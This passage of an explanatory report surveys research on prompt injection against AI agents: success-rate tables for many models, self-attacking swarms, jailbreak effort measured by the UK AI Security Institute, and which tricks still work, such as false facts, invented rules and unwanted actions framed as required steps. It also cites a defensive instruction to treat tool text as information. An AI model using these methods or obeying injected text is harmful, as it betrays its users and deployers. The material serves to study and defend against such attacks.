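| Kimi K3 | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94% | 99% | 99% |

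Against the same attacker, later Gemini models mostly resisted better than earlier ones, and Argon did best by a wide margin. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did very badly even though they score well on ordinary capability tests, which again suggests that capability alone doesn't protect a model.

Progress is less steady when the attacker improves along with the defender. When each model attacked itself, it succeeded within 150 tries in 83% of scenarios for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 18% for 3.7 Flash, 27% for 3.8 Flash and 13% for Argon. Defence made one large gain, between 3.6 and 3.7 Flash, and has roughly kept pace with attack since. A company that tests its new model only against last year's attacker would see steady progress instead.

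Practice helped the attacker as well. In the main tests, Argon used a fixed collection of strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model, and it beat 3.8 Flash in 66% of scenarios. When it instead started with none and added each strategy that worked, it won in 95%. When 3.8 Flash attacked Argon, seeing the defender's reasoning raised its success rate from 0% to 8%.

Kurakin and colleagues suggest that models that are better at other kinds of hacking also tend to be better at injection. Their evidence comes mostly from one model, Argon, which was by far the best at both. Among the four weaker attackers in the comparison, the better hackers were not consistently better at injection.

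These rates overstate the danger to a real user, because the researchers switched off the filters that normally surround the Gemini models and used harmless goals, which the agents had less reason to refuse. In a separate test with harmful goals, they left Google's filters on and used GLM-5.3 to attack Gemini 3.6 Flash. The swarm succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries. With harmless goals and no filters, the same attacker had succeeded against the same model in about 89% of scenarios within 150 tries. The filters, the harmful goals and the smaller number of tries could each explain part of that difference.

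As in Nasr and colleagues' tests, a fixed attack made the three open models look much safer than an adaptive one did. Reflection tried one fixed attack, a message posing as the user, on the same models in about 1,500 runs each. It worked in at most 0.2% of runs, while the swarm, with Argon attacking, beat all three in at least 95% of scenarios. But the goals and scaffolds differed, so the two results don't measure quite the same thing.

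The effort needed to trick a model may be a better measure of progress than the success rate of attacks, since an attacker who keeps trying usually gets through. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, measured this effort in time in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. Its experts looked for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work on many different harmful requests. For requests about biological weapons, they needed about 10 minutes to find one for one model and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, for another released six months later.

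The Institute still found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. Companies have also worked hardest on blocking help with biological weapons, and their safeguards there include filters outside the model, so the figure doesn't show that models in general became 40 times harder to trick. Seven hours of expert work will put off a casual attacker, but it is a small effort for a determined group that can reuse the jailbreak thousands of times.

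### The tricks that still work

Models have made the clearest progress against crude overrides, which tell the model to drop its instructions and do something else. Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, had five models turn industrial documents into standard forms, such as a safety summary for a chemical or a quality report. They added hostile text to the documents or to the prompt itself. These are the success rates for the two strongest models:

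| What the added text tried to do | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Override the instructions | 30% | 0% |
| Change the format | 46% | 1% |
| Leak information | 40% | 2% |
| Replace a true fact with a false one | 100% | 45% |

The paper calls the Claude model Sonnet 4.6 in one place and Sonnet 5 in another, so the exact version is unclear. In one run, Claude noticed an instruction to change a supplier's price to one cent, ignored it, and reported the real total of $11,040. In another, it warned that a document contained a confidential reference number but repeated the number in the warning.

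The 45% should be treated with some caution because half of the attacks in the study came at the end of the prompt, where a correction from the user would also appear. A model that accepts a correction there may be doing what its user wants. Watson and colleagues don't report Claude's rate separately for false facts that appeared only in the documents.

Zhang and colleagues controlled for this by stating in each task which source had the final say. In the refund case, the order record did, and the buyer tried to get a larger refund in six ways. Averaged over all their tasks and five models, these are the success rates of each kind of attack:

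| Kind of attack | Example from the refund case | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A false rule | policy adds the repair cost to refunds | 21.2% |
| A false limit on the options | the system can't process a smaller refund | 19.0% |
| A false statement of fact | the authorised total is higher | 18.6% |
| A direct instruction | issue the larger refund | 15.0% |
| A false consequence | a smaller refund will trigger a chargeback | 13.7% |
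| A false reading of the record | the amount shown leaves out repairs | 12.4% |

Falsehoods did not always work better than plain instructions. A buyer who invented a rule did better than one who simply demanded the money, but a buyer who threatened a chargeback did slightly worse than the one who demanded it. This fits the results for phishing emails, where urgency and appeals to authority made agents more careful.

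Falsehoods are harder to detect than direct instructions, though. A filter for removing injected text completely deleted about 80% of the direct instructions, but only about 30% of the false facts and false readings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 were also most likely to remark on manipulation when the attack was a direct instruction.

Crude overrides are also easy to defend against. Reflection added a few lines to the agent's instructions telling it to treat text from tools as information and not to take new orders from it. On one of Reflection's two tests, the success rate of the fixed attack fell from 43.4% to 1.1% for the open model Inkling 1T and from 32.5% to 5.2% for GPT-OSS-120B. Those lines don't address a buyer's false claim, because it contains no order.

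Attacks that present the extra action as a step the task requires also still work. Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-5 often carried out planted instructions because it treated them as prerequisites. It also finished the user's real task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so the user would have had little reason to suspect anything. The swarm's best attacker was also good at making the unwanted action look like a prerequisite, in wording that didn't arouse suspicion.

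People fall for both tricks. A forged invoice with new bank details presents a false fact, and a caller who says head office needs a form completed first is inventing a prerequisite. But most people would wonder why booking a tutor requires their heart rate, so an agent that accepts such a step is missing something a person would probably notice. By contrast, a new clerk might well believe an invented refund policy.

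The gap is therefore probably closing fastest for tricks that would hardly ever fool a person. A new model doesn't change how easily people fall for a given message, so the gap shrinks when models are fooled less often, even if nobody has measured the human rate. For plausible falsehoods, it is unclear how large the gap was to begin with. If a third of new clerks would accept the false refund policy, the models in Zhang and colleagues' study were already harder to fool than people.

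### Forecasts

Schneier wrote in July 2026 that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases of it. A reader fairly objected that the paper Schneier linked is about jailbreaks, and that models with a different design might not share the weakness. Schneier's claim about developers' progress is better supported, and the results for Opus 5 are an example.

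According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and compared it to scams and social engineering, which have never gone away either. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre takes much the same view.

A more optimistic view is that training against attacks will be enough if developers do it constantly and on a large scale. The Decoder's headline about Opus 5 suggests this for browsers, though its article says that only the combination of model and protective software brought the attack success rate to zero. Automated attackers could make such training much more thorough. Kurakin and colleagues mention GPT-Red, a 2026 project by Eric Wallace and colleagues in which an attacking model and a defending model improve by playing against each other. Howe's finding that this kind of training works better on larger models also supports the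 optimistic view.

Training a model against attacks may not be enough to make it hard to trick. The Go program KataGo went through several rounds of such training and still lost to a new attacker. Kurakin and colleagues' own results led them to advise developers not to rely on training the model alone. The strongest reply is that a defender doesn't have to win every time. Argon resisted attacks by a swarm of its own copies in two-thirds of the scenarios, with up to 320 tries each, and few attackers could make that many attempts on a real company without somebody noticing.

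Even at a low success rate, too many attacks may succeed if agents take on much more work. Suppose a company's agents read 1,000 hostile messages a month. About 31 would succeed at GPT-5.6 Sol's single-attempt rate of 3.1%, and about two at Opus 5's rate of 0.2%. If the company then gave its agents 15 times as much to read, and attackers sent 15 times as many messages, about 30 a month would succeed even with Opus 5.
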